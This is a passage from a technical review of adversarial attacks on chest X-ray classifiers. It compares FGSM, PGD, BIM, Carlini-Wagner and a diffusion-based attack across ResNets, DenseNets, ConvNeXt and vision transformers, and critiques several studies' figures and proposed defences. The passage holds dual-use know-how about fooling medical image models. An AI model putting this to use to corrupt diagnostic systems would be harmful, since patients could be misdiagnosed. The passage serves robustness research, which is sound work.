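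Average pooling reduced the damage from transferred attacks. NASNet-Large lost 13 or 14 points with average pooling and 20 to 22 with max pooling. If the surrogate's pooling changed too, the smaller loss could be due to weaker perturbations rather than a more robust target. Average pooling gave no protection against white-box gradient attacks, and its effect on the other attacks was mixed. A local search for sensitive pixels cut NASNet-Large's accuracy to 0.32 with max pooling and had no effect with average pooling, but Gaussian noise hurt Inception-ResNet-v2 more with average pooling (accuracy of 0.14, compared with 0.32 with max pooling). Changing a single pixel had no effect on any of the four networks. One transferred attack, a reduction in contrast, raised Inception-ResNet-v2's accuracy from 0.70 to 0.81.

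### Budgets below one shade

To rank attacks, a study needs budgets at which some of them still fail. Ma, Niu and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Based Medical Image Analysis Systems*, varied the budget from 0.2/255 to 5/255 and ran all four attacks on ResNet-50 classifiers. They used images from ChestX-ray14 with exactly one label. The first task had two classes, no finding and pneumothorax. The second added mass, and the third added nodule. Each had between 8,383 and 10,396 test images. These are the percentages still classified correctly:

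| Task and budget | Clean | FGSM | BIM | PGD | Carlini-Wagner (L∞) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 classes, 0.3/255 | 93.99 | 16.26 | 1.60 | 0.56 | 0.49 |
| 3 classes, 0.3/255 | 90.01 | 10.07 | 0.72 | 0.30 | 1.84 |
| 4 classes, 0.3/255 | 84.26 | 3.01 | 0.19 | 0.08 | 0.17 |
| 2 classes, 1/255 | 93.99 | 1.90 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 3 classes, 1/255 | 90.01 | 2.14 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 4 classes, 1/255 | 84.26 | 0.74 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

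The iterative attacks consistently degrade the classifiers much more than FGSM does. On the two-class task at the smaller perturbation budget, FGSM left about 1,360 radiographs correctly classified, while PGD left 47.

BIM was slightly less effective than PGD in all three tasks at 0.3/255, possibly because of the step settings rather than PGD's random start. BIM took 40 steps of ε/40, so a pixel reached its limit only if every step moved it in the same direction. PGD took 20 steps of ε/10, which add up to twice the limit. With equal step settings, the difference might disappear.

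The column for the Carlini-Wagner attack needs more care. Ma and colleagues used the version that runs PGD with the Carlini-Wagner margin as its loss, so it has the same L∞ budget as the other three. With only two classes, this is practically the same attack as ordinary PGD. Let $m$ be the logit of the correct class minus the logit of the other class. The cross-entropy loss and its gradient are then

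$$J = \log\big(1+e^{-m}\big) \qquad\qquad \nabla_x J = -\frac{1}{1+e^{m}}\,\nabla_x m$$

Because the fraction is always positive, the sign function discards it. Raising the cross-entropy and lowering the margin therefore move every pixel in the same direction, at least until the margin loss reaches its floor of −κ and stops changing. The difference between 0.56% and 0.49% is about six images, and it must come from the starting points, the floor or rounding in the computation. The losses differ only with three or more classes. On the three-class task, the margin did worse than cross-entropy, leaving 184 images correctly classified, compared with 30 for PGD. Croce and Hein found a clear advantage for the margin, but on classifiers hardened against attacks.

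These budgets may be even smaller than they look, because Ma and colleagues scaled pixels from −1 to 1. If ε applies on that scale, 1/255 is half a shade and 0.3/255 is 0.15 of a shade. Either way, saving the image as an 8-bit file would erase changes made at 0.3/255.

On clean images, accuracy on the two-class task was 93.99%, but the AUC was only 0.61. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen diseased image scores higher than a randomly chosen healthy one. This always happens when the classifier classifies both correctly, so the AUC is at least sensitivity times specificity. An AUC of 0.61 is therefore compatible with 94% accuracy only if the smaller class, surely pneumothorax, makes up no more than about 16% of the images. With so few diseased images, the accuracies under attack mostly measure how easily an attack turns a healthy radiograph into a false alarm, and much less how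 easily it hides a pneumothorax.

The AUC is also oddly low, given that the ResNet-50 in *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems* had nearly the same accuracy on the same kind of task and an AUC of 0.937. Perhaps Ma and colleagues calculated their AUC from yes-or-no predictions instead of scores, which would make it the average of sensitivity and specificity. In that case, their classifier detected only 22% to 29% of the pneumothoraces before any attack.

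They conclude that tasks with more classes are easier to attack. For FGSM at 0.3/255, this holds after correcting for clean accuracy. The share of originally correct answers that stayed correct was 17% with two classes, 11% with three and 4% with four. But the Carlini-Wagner version and FGSM at 1/255 both did worst on three classes. The added classes also differ in difficulty, and mass and nodule are easy to confuse because they differ mainly in size.

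### Are radiographs easier to attack than photographs?

Ma and colleagues argue that medical images are much easier to attack than photographs, which they say often require perturbations of more than 8/255. The comparison is uneven because the figure for photographs comes from Kurakin and colleagues' *targeted* attacks, which have to produce one particular wrong answer, while Ma and colleagues count any wrong answer on a radiograph as a success.

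Untargeted attacks on photographs can also succeed with tiny changes. The original Carlini-Wagner attack needed a mean L2 norm of 0.32 on colour photographs. On the two-class radiographs, PGD at 0.3/255 fooled the classifier on more than 99% of images, and a perturbation of that size has an L2 norm of at most 0.46 across three colour channels. Because the first figure is a mean and the second is an upper bound, we can't tell from them which images are easier to attack, but they don't suggest a gap as wide as the one Ma and colleagues describe.

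Their first explanation is texture. They drew saliency maps, which mark the pixels where a change would affect the loss most, and found that the sensitive regions were much larger in some medical images than in photographs. Rich biological texture might draw the network's attention to areas unrelated to the disease. They call this only a partial answer, because photographs can be complex too. *Auto encoder-based defense mechanism against popular adversarial attacks in deep learning* (Ashraf, Siddiqi and Farooq, 2024) summarizes an experiment by Kovalev and Voynov that gives some evidence against the texture explanation. Microscope images of tissue, which are also rich in texture, withstood PGD better than chest X-rays did.

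They favour the explanation that the networks are too complex for the task. Their ResNet-50's internal responses to medical images looked much simpler than its responses to photographs, which suggested that a network built to recognize a thousand kinds of object had far more capacity than it needed. They also moved images along two attack directions and plotted the loss, which rose steeply around medical images and stayed fairly flat around photographs. But the plots mostly repeat the finding, since a steeply rising loss is what makes an image easy to attack. Showing that excess capacity is the cause would require training networks of different sizes on the same images.

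*On the role of deep learning model complexity in adversarial robustness* has such a comparison, with PGD attacks on ResNets of four depths. These are the accuracies before and after the attack, in percent:

| Images and budget | ResNet-8 | ResNet-20 | ResNet-32 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-ray, ε = 10 | 94.0 → 82.1 | 88.3 → 74.1 | 84.9 → 73.0 | 89.9 → 61.1 |
| Skin, ε = 1 | 88.1 → 82.4 | 89.6 → 74.5 | 88.0 → 80.0 | 89.6 → 74.9 |
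| Retinal scan (OCT), ε = 4 | 78.1 → 47.3 | 71.0 → 62.6 | 62.8 → 57.1 | 88.7 → 68.0 |

On chest X-rays, the deepest network lost 29 points and the others lost 12 to 14, which is consistent with the idea that excess capacity makes a network more vulnerable. On retinal scans, the shallowest network lost the most, 31 points, and ResNet-50 was the most accurate both before and after the attack. Results on skin images show no steady trend with depth. Excess capacity may therefore contribute to the weakness of chest X-ray classifiers, but it doesn't explain vulnerability across medical images in general.

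In the same table, ResNet-50 kept 61% accuracy on chest X-rays at ε = 10, whereas Ma and colleagues' ResNet-50 fell to 0% at ε = 1/255. If ε = 10 means 10/255, the perturbation limit was ten times larger but the attack did far less damage. Different units, a weaker search for adversarial perturbations, or differences in how the classifiers were trained could each explain this.

### When PGD barely lowers the AUC

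Pal and colleagues ran FGSM, PGD and the Carlini-Wagner attack on a DenseNet, a ResNet and an EfficientNet in August 2026. One task was to detect atelectasis, and the other covered many diseases. These are the AUCs, with their own diffusion-based attack in the last row of each task:

| Task | Attack | DenseNet | ResNet | EfficientNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atelectasis | Clean | 0.793 | 0.756 | 0.678 |
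| | FGSM | 0.499 | 0.733 | 0.649 |
| | PGD | 0.453 | 0.745 | 0.663 |
| | Carlini-Wagner | 0.450 | 0.689 | 0.534 |
| | Diffusion | 0.389 | 0.565 | 0.403 |
| Many diseases | Clean | 0.832 | 0.781 | 0.799 |
| | FGSM | 0.523 | 0.516 | 0.523 |
| | PGD | 0.564 | 0.503 | 0.496 |
| | Carlini-Wagner | 0.537 | 0.538 | 0.508 |
| | Diffusion | 0.488 | 0.453 | 0.444 |

PGD reduced the ResNet's performance on the atelectasis task by only 0.011. Such a small drop would be remarkable for an undefended network, and the rest of the table suggests that the attack failed. PGD did less damage than FGSM in three of the six comparisons, although a working iterative attack should do at least as much. The paper gives no budget, number of steps or pixel scale for any of the three standard attacks, so readers cannot tell what went wrong.

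The small losses are harder to believe because Pal and colleagues describe the FGSM noise as conspicuous. Their FGSM images had a mean structural similarity (SSIM) to the originals of 0.52, where 1 means identical, compared with 0.81 for PGD and 0.85 for Carlini-Wagner. The gap between FGSM and PGD does not prove that their budgets differed, because *Securing the Diagnosis of Medical Imaging* also found lower similarity for FGSM at equal budgets. But visible noise must be far larger than one shade, and an FGSM change of one shade was enough to cut the accuracy of Ma and colleagues' ResNet-50 to under 2%. Random changes would be expected to produce visible noise that hardly affects the ranking, and a mistake in the pixel scale or the gradient could have the same effect.

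On atelectasis, the Carlini-Wagner attack was the strongest of the three standard attacks, but it too was much weaker than it should have been. With no limit on its distortion, it should bring the AUC down to 0. It left the AUC at 0.69, so it failed on many images, perhaps because it ran for too few iterations or used too small a value of $c$. On many diseases, it was the weakest of the three against the ResNet and the second strongest against the other two networks. The attacks can't be ranked by strength from these numbers.

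The paper's own attack uses Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model, to encode the radiograph, add noise and reconstruct it under the prompt "chest X-ray image of *t* pathology", where *t* is a placeholder with no fixed meaning. The attack adjusts the text encoder so that the reconstruction fools the classifier, and leaves the image generator and the classifier unchanged. The resulting images gave the lowest AUC in all six columns and had the highest similarity, 0.91. However, the attack does not limit the change to each pixel, and the clinician read some of the images differently afterwards, so these results do not show that it outperforms PGD at equal strength.

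Pal and colleagues then tested defences on the multi-disease EfficientNet, whose clean AUC was 0.799. Blurring the images or compressing them as JPEGs raised the AUC under attack by at most 0.04. Adversarial training helped more. When adversarial images made up 75% of the samples, the AUC rose from 0.496 to 0.599 under PGD, from 0.508 to 0.599 under Carlini-Wagner, from 0.523 to 0.581 under FGSM and from 0.444 to 0.536 under the diffusion attack.

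The paper's defence adds pre-generated adversarial images to the training set, whereas the usual method computes new ones against the network as it learns. The paper does not report whether the final attacks were recomputed on the retrained classifier. If they were not, part of the gain may exist only because perturbations made for the old network work less well on the new one. The paper also omits the clean AUC after retraining, so the defence's effect on performance with unaltered images is unknown.

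### Pneumonia and COVID-19

Some of the published results on pneumonia can't be used. Ashraf and colleagues ran FGSM and PGD, each at five budgets from 0.001 to 0.4, against three classifiers that sort the Guangzhou children's radiographs into normal, bacterial pneumonia and viral pneumonia. Clean accuracy was 83% to 86%. Accuracy under attack was between 28% and 38% in all 30 combinations of classifier, attack and budget, with no trend as the budget grew 400-fold.

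An accuracy of about 33% is roughly what guessing among three classes would give, and a white-box attack that works should push accuracy far lower. For the clean images, a second table lists recall (sensitivity), averaged over the classes by size, as 0.33 to 0.38. Recall weighted this way equals accuracy, so it should have been about 0.84. The evaluation seems to have matched images with the wrong labels, which would give about 33% whatever the attack did. The headline figure, a 67% drop in accuracy for VGG16 under PGD, is a separate mistake. Accuracy fell from 86% to 33%, a drop of 53 points, and 67% is the share of wrong answers after the attack.

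*Defending against adversarial attacks on Covid-19 classifier* (Kansal, Krishna and colleagues, 2022) tested a more realistic threat by computing FGSM and PGD perturbations on a VGG-19 and using them against COVID-Net, which has a different architecture and a clean accuracy of 92.6%. Ashraf and colleagues put the largest loss of accuracy at 23% for FGSM and 20% for PGD. PGD can fit its perturbation so closely to the surrogate model, here the VGG-19, that less of it carries over to the target, so FGSM's small lead is not evidence that the PGD attack failed. Kansal and colleagues drew ε at random from 0.8 to 8, so the result cannot be tied to one perturbation budget.

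Ashraf and colleagues also cite two COVID-19 studies in which FGSM did more damage than PGD. Gougeh attacked five convolutional networks and found average losses of up to 41.1% for FGSM and 25.5% for PGD. Tripathi and Mishra found losses of 49.3% for FGSM and 41.5% for PGD. Ashraf and colleagues classify both studies as black-box tests, and if that is right, FGSM's larger effect is plausible. If the attacks were white-box, PGD probably had poor settings.

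Weak random noise can undo even a very damaging attack. In *Robust Detection of Directional Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks*, Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska (2026) attacked pneumonia classifiers with FGSM, BIM, PGD and DeepFool, then added such noise to both attacked and clean images. The noise usually restored the original prediction for attacked images and left predictions for clean images unchanged. Their detector flags an image if the noise moves its score by more than two standard deviations of the shift seen in clean images. On radiographs, it caught 90.5% to 99.3% of attacked images, depending on the attack and the network, and wrongly flagged 1.0% to 5.2% of clean ones.

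Ma and colleagues had similar success with a detector that uses the network's internal features. Trained only on FGSM images, it detected BIM, PGD and Carlini-Wagner images perfectly. Neither study used attacks designed to evade the detector, and an attacker who knew about the added noise could look for a perturbation that still works despite it.

### Which attack is strongest?

For white-box attacks under an L∞ budget, the reliable results show only that FGSM is weaker than BIM and PGD, which are similarly strong. Rao and colleagues also found a gap between FGSM and PGD on CheXpert. Attacks using the Carlini-Wagner margin loss are about as strong as BIM and PGD under the same budget, and there is no evidence that this loss beats cross-entropy on undefended chest X-ray classifiers.

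BIM, PGD and Carlini-Wagner each cut accuracy to 0.00% on all three of Ma and colleagues' tasks with a budget of one grey level (1/255), so they reach their full effect at or below that budget. On an undefended network, their effects differ only at smaller budgets, which an 8-bit file cannot represent. Larger budgets are useful for testing hardened classifiers, such as the adversarially trained ones in *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, which kept most of their balanced accuracy at 4/255.

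One shade may not be enough for every kind of chest X-ray classifier, because the evidence comes from ResNet-50 on tasks with one label per image. Ghamizi and colleagues, who tested multi-label classifiers, argue that robustness varies a great deal with the dataset and other choices, but without clean k-accuracy figures, the size of their attacks' effect is unclear. Lee and colleagues report that a ResNet-50 for tuberculosis and COVID-19 kept 53.5% accuracy under BIM, but some of their other figures are hard to reconcile.

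The original Carlini-Wagner attack cannot be ranked in this order because its result is the size of the change to the image, measured by the L2 norm, rather than a success rate. Pal and colleagues do not report the L2 norms, so their results cannot show how small a change can hide a disease.

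## Do some convolutional networks withstand the attacks better than others?

One small convolutional network kept 88% accuracy on chest X-rays under a PGD attack that reduced a ResNet-50's accuracy to less than 1%. The other differences between convolutional networks are smaller or less reliable, and several reverse when the test images or the measure change. None of the comparisons below separates the effect of architecture from the effects of training, image size and chance, though architecture may well matter.

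### Are smaller networks more robust?

The claim that they are comes mainly from *On the role of deep learning model complexity in adversarial robustness*, which compared five networks on the Guangzhou children's radiographs in 2022. Four were ResNets with 8 to 50 layers. The fifth, CBR-LargeT, is a plain stack of five convolutional layers without shortcuts. The researchers trained each network ten times from random weights, on a new random split of the images each time, and attacked about 150 test images from each class. The table gives the mean accuracy at ε = 1, in percent, with the standard deviation over the ten runs:

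| | CBR-LargeT | ResNet-8 | ResNet-20 | ResNet-32 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 96.4 ± 1.8 | 97.4 ± 1.0 | 97.5 ± 1.2 | 97.4 ± 1.0 | 96.9 ± 1.3 |
| FGSM | 88.8 ± 2.1 | 24.6 ± 11.1 | 15.1 ± 10.7 | 5.8 ± 3.3 | 9.4 ± 5.8 |
| PGD | 88.4 ± 2.3 | 15.1 ± 10.0 | 7.1 ± 9.3 | 0.4 ± 0.6 | 0.8 ± 1.2 |

The paper does not state the unit of ε, but it must be one grey level. Pixel values ran from 0 to 1, and on that scale ε = 1 would let the attack turn any radiograph into any other, which no network could withstand.

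All five networks were about equally accurate on clean images, so clean performance can't explain why CBR-LargeT did so much better under attack. The gap is far larger than the variation between runs. However, the attack budget for this table was chosen to show the most and least robust networks as far apart as possible, so the gap is smaller at other budgets. Among the ResNets, having fewer layers did not consistently help. ResNet-8 clearly beat the two deepest networks, but its lead over ResNet-20 could be due to chance, and ResNet-32 and ResNet-50 did equally badly under PGD.

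CBR-LargeT is also probably not the smallest network, although the paper describes it as the least complex. Its filters cover 7 by 7 pixels, and their number starts at 32 and doubles with each layer, giving about 8.5 million weights in total. ResNet-20 and ResNet-32 in their usual form each have fewer than half a million. CBR-LargeT therefore probably has many times more weights than three of the networks it beat. If size explains the result, the relevant measure is depth rather than the number of weights. But CBR-LargeT also differs from the ResNets in its large filters, its lack of shortcuts and its pooling after every layer, and any of these could be the cause.

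A failed attack is a less likely explanation. PGD did slightly more damage than FGSM, as it should. Both attacks also aimed at the wrong class $t$ by lowering its loss, and the gradient of that loss with respect to the class's logit is

$$\frac{\partial(-\log p_t)}{\partial z_t} = p_t - 1$$

When the network is confident in the right answer, $p_t$ is close to 0 and this gradient is close to its largest size, so it avoids the vanishing that defeats untargeted attacks on overconfident networks. The paper doesn't report a transfer attack or a gradient-free search, either of which would have been a useful further check.

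The researchers explain the result with saliency maps and t-SNE plots, which show the networks' internal features in two dimensions. The sensitive pixels of CBR-LargeT lay mostly in the relevant anatomy, while those of ResNet-50 were scattered. In the t-SNE plots, ResNet-50's images lay closer to the boundary between the classes than CBR-LargeT's did. This second argument is weak because t-SNE keeps similar images together but does not preserve distances, so an image that looks close to the boundary may still need a large perturbation to cross it.

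The accuracies at ε = 10 quoted earlier from this study come from a second set of ResNets, adversarially trained at 3/255. That training is probably why its ResNet-50 withstood a change of ten shades better than the ResNet-50 of Ma and colleagues withstood a change of one. The deepest network lost by far the most accuracy, and the losses of the other three show no clear order. This comparison did not include CBR-LargeT.

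The paper concludes that, after adversarial training, the network with the best clean accuracy will probably be the most robust. On chest X-rays, however, its ResNet-50 had the second-best clean accuracy but the worst accuracy under attack.

Other studies give mixed evidence on the effect of depth. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Deep Diagnostic Models by Adversarial Attack*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2021) found that deeper ResNets were less robust on skin images. Under four steps of PGD at 4/255, accuracy was 36% for ResNet-50, 25% for ResNet-101 and 15% for ResNet-152. The shallower VGG-19 did best, with 53%, although its standard version has more weights than any of these ResNets. This again suggests that depth matters more than the number of weights. On chest X-rays, however, Rafferty and colleagues found that ResNet-101 was among the three networks most robust to FGSM and PGD,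 while ResNet-50 was not.

### ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121

Ghamizi and colleagues compared their DenseNet-121 for the three combined datasets with a ResNet-50 that had the same training data. The attack was again PGD at one shade, and the measure was k-robust accuracy, the overlap between the top k predicted labels and the top k true ones. The results are in percent:

| Test images | DenseNet-121, k = 1 | ResNet-50, k = 1 | DenseNet-121, k = 3 | ResNet-50, k = 3 |
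|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChestX-ray14 | 4.78 | 3.31 | 32.12 | 22.25 |
| CheXpert | 5.56 | 2.56 | 19.09 | 30.91 |
| PadChest | 8.62 | 11.44 | 37.69 | 39.31 |

Under attack, DenseNet-121 has higher k-accuracy than ResNet-50 on ChestX-ray14 images and lower k-accuracy on PadChest images. On CheXpert images, DenseNet-121 is ahead at k = 1, but ResNet-50 is ahead by almost 12 points at k = 3. Averaged over the three test sets, the networks are nearly equal, with DenseNet-121 at 6.3% and ResNet-50 at 5.8% for k = 1, and at 29.6% and 30.8% for k = 3. The results don't include k-accuracy on clean images, so even the large differences may have existed before the attack.

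Training data made a much bigger difference than architecture. When Ghamizi and colleagues kept the DenseNet-121 architecture and changed only the training data, 3-robust accuracy varied by 29 to 40 points on each test set. Changing the architecture moved it by 2 to 12 points.

The ResNet also takes larger images, which should have made it more than twice as vulnerable under the square-root rule of Simon-Gabriel and colleagues, yet it withstood the attack better in three of the six comparisons. Either the rule does not hold for these trained networks, something else about the ResNet compensates, or the attack did too little damage for the difference to show.

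### MobileNet and ConvNeXt

Li, Pang and Li (2024), in *The Robustness of Deep Learning Models to Adversarial Attacks*, compared MobileNet, ResNet-152 and a vision transformer on ChestX-ray8, the first version of ChestX-ray14. Their attacks included FGSM and AutoAttack. All the networks lost accuracy, but MobileNet was more robust than ResNet-152, which they attribute to its sparser parameters. MobileNet has far fewer weights than ResNet-152 but also far fewer layers, so the comparison can't show which difference, if either, made it more robust.

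*Adversarial Robustness of Deep Learning in Medical Imaging* (Neethunath, Gladston Raj and Pradeepan, 2025) reports a different ranking on skin images. It used AutoAttack to test five convolutional networks: ResNet, DenseNet, MobileNetV2, EfficientNet-B2 and ConvNeXt, which borrows design ideas from transformers. After standard training, all five were highly vulnerable. After adversarial training, ConvNeXt did best, with about 74% accuracy under attack, while MobileNetV2 and EfficientNet-B2 were especially hard to defend.

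The paper puts ConvNeXt's lead over the mobile networks at more than 25%, but it also contrasts ConvNeXt's 74% with 0–7% for lightweight networks. The second comparison is probably between an adversarially trained ConvNeXt and lightweight networks with standard training. If so, the lead of more than 25% is the fair figure.

*Adversarial Fragility and Language Vulnerability in Clinical AI*, a 2026 paper on chest X-rays, also describes ConvNeXt as more robust and attributes this to its larger filters and its ability to relate distant parts of an image. CBR-LargeT also has large filters, which makes the explanation somewhat plausible. But when Rafferty and colleagues compared seven convolutional networks on MIMIC-CXR, neither of the two ConvNeXts was among the three most robust to FGSM and PGD, which were ResNet-101, DenseNet-161 and ResNeXt-101 (a ResNet whose blocks run many narrow convolutions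 in parallel).

That result is also weak evidence against ConvNeXt. On clean images, the two ConvNeXts had mean AUCs of 0.69 and 0.65, compared with 0.81 to 0.85 for the other five networks. They evidently trained badly, perhaps because all seven networks used the same learning rate and made at most 20 passes through the data. If the attack success rate counts every wrong answer, poor clean performance alone would make them look vulnerable.

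### Other reasons for a difference

Clean performance can also distort a ranking in the opposite direction. Under the attack that Rafferty and colleagues built from altered radiology reports, DenseNet-161 and the larger ConvNeXt ended with almost the same AUC, 0.52 and 0.53. DenseNet-161's AUC fell by 0.32 and ConvNeXt's by only 0.12, but ConvNeXt lost less because it started from a lower clean AUC, so ranking the two by the drop would make it look far more robust than it was. Clean performance does not explain every difference, though. EfficientNetV2-S had the best clean AUC of the seven networks and was still not among the three most robust to FGSM and PGD.

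Networks can also start from different weights. *Brain Tumor Classifiers Under Attack* (Deem, Goodman and colleagues, 2026) compared variants of ResNet on brain MRI scans and found a ResNeXt the most robust, which the researchers attribute to its parallel convolutions. Their ordinary ResNet started from weights learned on photographs, and they froze its early layers and later retrained only the last part. They describe no such procedure for the ResNeXts, so the difference in robustness may come from how much each network could adapt to medical images. Curl and colleagues avoided this problem by giving all their networks weights learned on photographs and no medical training, but we can learn little from such networks about working chest X-ray classifiers.

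Image size is hard to correct for afterwards. When Deem and colleagues shrank their brain scans from 512 by 512 to 160 by 160 pixels, robustness fell, although by the square-root rule the networks should have become about three times less vulnerable. Robustness fell especially when training also left out flipped and rotated copies of the images, even though clean accuracy sometimes stayed high. This result is from brain scans rather than chest X-rays, but it is a good reason to give all the networks in a comparison images of the same size.

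The choice of dataset can hide a difference between architectures. *Systematic Evaluation of Robustness in Fine-tuned Models* (2026) retrained ResNet, DenseNet and MobileNet on four sets of small photographs and digits. The highest accuracy under attack ranged from 22% to 77% for ResNet and from 21% to 78% for DenseNet, depending on the dataset and attack.

Finally, training each network only once can produce the wrong ranking. In the model-complexity study, ResNet-8 kept 15.1% accuracy under PGD on average and ResNet-20 kept 7.1%, but both figures varied by about 10 points from run to run. If accuracy is normally distributed across runs, a researcher who trained each network once would see ResNet-20 ahead about 28% of the time. Accuracy can't fall below zero, so this is only a rough estimate. Most comparisons of architectures report a single figure for each network, so readers can't tell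 how much it varies between runs.

### Why standard training leaves little to rank

Standard training adjusts a network until it classifies clean images correctly, but it puts no limit on how steeply the logits change with the pixels. Let $m$ be the margin by which the network gets an image right. If the logits change roughly linearly, the smallest budget that causes an error is

$$\varepsilon^* \approx \frac{m}{\sum_i |\partial m/\partial x_i|}$$

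The sum is large because it runs over every pixel. One architecture may have half the slope of another and therefore twice the $\varepsilon^*$. But if $\varepsilon^*$ is only a fraction of a shade, a budget of several shades is many times larger than it in both networks.

Suppose the median $\varepsilon^*$ is 0.15 shades for one network and 0.3 for another, and about two thirds of each network's images lie within a factor of two of its median. If the values follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the networks still classify 34% and 72% of the images correctly at a budget of 0.2 shades, but only 0.01% and 0.3% at 2 shades. Both networks would therefore appear to fail completely in a test at 2 shades, although the second is twice as robust as the first.

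Most standard-trained networks can therefore be ranked only under perturbations of about one shade or less. This ranking may help explain how architecture affects robustness, but it has little practical value because two shades are enough to defeat both networks in the example. CBR-LargeT would be an exception if other researchers reproduced its 88% at one shade under stronger attacks.

### Adversarially trained chest X-ray classifiers

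Adversarial training raises $\varepsilon^*$ far enough for networks to differ at budgets of several shades. In the model-complexity study, the accuracies of four adversarially trained ResNets on chest X-rays ranged from 61% to 82% at ten shades. But the paper doesn't report how much these accuracies vary between runs, and all four networks belong to the same family.

Xu and colleagues attacked CheXNet, a DenseNet-121 that detects the 14 diseases in ChestX-ray14. Without any defence, four steps of PGD at 4/255 lowered its accuracy from 86.5% to about 45% and its AUC from 0.807 to 0.308. The same attack reduced the accuracy of their skin and retina classifiers, which have other architectures, to 0%. This difference does not show that DenseNet-121 is more robust, because its accuracy presumably counts the 14 yes-or-no answers for each radiograph separately, and the attack would have to make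 every answer wrong to reach 0%. The attack still badly damaged the classifier, whose AUC fell far below chance.

With standard adversarial training, the network kept 81.6% accuracy under this attack, and 83.9% when the researchers varied the budget and the number of steps during training. A classifier that never reported any disease would score even higher, because most ChestX-ray14 images show at most one of the 14 diseases.

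Another of their results adds to this suspicion. They applied ordinary changes like blur, noise and rotation to the test images in small steps. Before the defence, the network's prediction flipped between neighbouring steps 38% of the time, and afterwards only 0.3% of the time. A very robust classifier would behave like this, but so would one that gives almost the same answer for every image. The retrained network's AUC would help distinguish between the two, but the paper reports only its accuracy.

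Adversarial training does not have to make a chest X-ray classifier worse on clean images. *Advancing diagnostic performance and clinical usability of neural networks via adversarial training* found no significant difference in clean AUC between an adversarially trained network and a standard one. This required a large training set and a change to batch normalization, which rescales a network's internal values by the mean and spread of the current batch of images. Clean and adversarial images have different means and spreads, so the researchers normalized them separately. They suspect that other groups lost clean performance by normalizing both kinds together. The adversarially trained network also did well on 22,433 radiographs from a hospital that had supplied no training images.

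This detail could also affect a ranking of architectures. ResNet, DenseNet, MobileNet and EfficientNet all use batch normalization, while ConvNeXt normalizes each image separately. A benchmark that trains every network with one shared normalization may therefore put all of them except ConvNeXt at a disadvantage. This could explain part of ConvNeXt's lead on skin images, although nobody seems to have tested it.

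### An experiment that would isolate architecture

A fair comparison would train every network on the same radiographs at the same size, with the same labels and the same split by patient. The networks would all start from random weights or all from the same kind of pre-training, with no frozen layers. The poorly trained ConvNeXts suggest that using one learning rate for every network would be unfair, so each network should be tuned separately until the clean AUCs are nearly equal. The attacks should then use only images that all the networks classify correctly.

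The number of training runs needed depends on how small a difference the study is meant to detect. If accuracy under attack varies by 10 points from run to run, as it did for ResNet-8, a study needs about 16 runs per architecture for an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 10 points, and about 63 for a difference of 5 points. That many runs would take a lot of compute for large networks, but the small ones in this debate train quickly.

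Each network would need a standard version, tested with budgets from about 0.05 shades to 1 shade, and an adversarially trained version, tested with budgets from 1 shade to about 10. The attacks should use a margin loss, several restarts and at least one gradient-free search, and the results should include the median smallest perturbation. Testing on images from a second hospital would show whether the networks' order holds on different data, which it did not for ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121.

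Even if a difference in robustness passed all these tests, it wouldn't show which part of the network caused it, because the networks differ in many ways at once. To find the cause, researchers would have to change one part at a time. CBR-LargeT is a good place to start because its advantage is so large. If it loses its robustness when its filters shrink from 7 by 7 to 3 by 3 pixels, and a ResNet gains robustness when its filters grow, then filter size is probably the cause. Researchers could test shortcuts, pooling and depth the same way.

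## Are vision transformers more or less vulnerable than convolutional networks?

White-box attacks can badly degrade the performance of both vision transformers and convolutional networks on chest X-rays, but nobody seems to have shown which family fails at smaller perturbations. In early studies on photographs, transformers were more robust, but that advantage disappeared when researchers trained both families the same way. Two chest X-ray studies from 2026 compare the families directly, but neither establishes which is more vulnerable.

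### What self-attention could change

A transformer represents each patch of the radiograph by a token, which is a list of numbers. In each self-attention layer, patch $i$ receives a weighted average of information from all patches $j$:

$$\sum_j a_{ij}\,v_j, \qquad a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i\cdot k_j/\sqrt d)}{\sum_l \exp(q_i\cdot k_l/\sqrt d)}$$

The layer computes the vectors $q$, $k$ and $v$ from the tokens, and $d$ is the length of $q$ and $k$. A perturbation can therefore change both a patch's content $v_j$ and the weights $a_{ij}$, which determine how much each patch counts. The filters of a trained convolutional network have fixed weights, which a perturbation cannot change. *AMGAA*, a paper on attacks against transformers, describes Patch-Fool, a method that disrupts self-attention by altering a few critical patches. Transformers may be more vulnerable than convolutional networks to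 this kind of attack.

The averaging may also protect a transformer against a small blemish. The weights $a_{ij}$ add up to 1, so a change to a few patches with small weights has little effect on the result. But an attack with an L∞ budget can change all 196 patches at once. If it shifts every $v_j$ in the same direction, the average shifts just as far.

Transformers also tend to differ from older convolutional networks in ways that have nothing to do with attention. Their training usually includes stronger augmentation, which means random alterations of the training images. Between layers, they usually apply the function GELU, while ResNet and DenseNet apply ReLU:

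$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x)=\max(0,x) \qquad\qquad \mathrm{GELU}(x)=x\,\Phi(x)$$

where Φ is again the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The slope of ReLU jumps from 0 to 1 at $x=0$, while the slope of GELU changes gradually. Any of these differences could make transformers look more robust in a comparison that does not control for them.

### Photographs and matched training

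Early evidence on transformers' robustness was already mixed. *Understanding Robustness of Transformers for Image Classification* (2021) found them more robust than ResNets of equal size when both were trained only on the standard ImageNet photographs. After pre-training on a larger collection, the ResNets did better under FGSM and the transformers under PGD. *Towards Robust Vision Transformer* (2021) also found most transformers more robust than convolutional networks of similar size, but noted that restricting attention to small windows made Swin less robust.

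Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021), in *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?*, objected that earlier comparisons had used networks that differed in size and training. They compared a ResNet-50 with DeiT-S, a transformer with about as many weights and almost the same clean accuracy on ImageNet (76.9% and 76.8%). Under AutoAttack with a perturbation limit of 0.001, which is about a quarter of one step on the 0–255 brightness scale if pixels run from 0 to 1, the ResNet kept 17.8% accuracy and the transformer 22.1%. At a limit of 4/255, both fell to 0%.

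They then adversarially trained both networks at 4/255 and attacked them with the same budget. These are the accuracies in percent:

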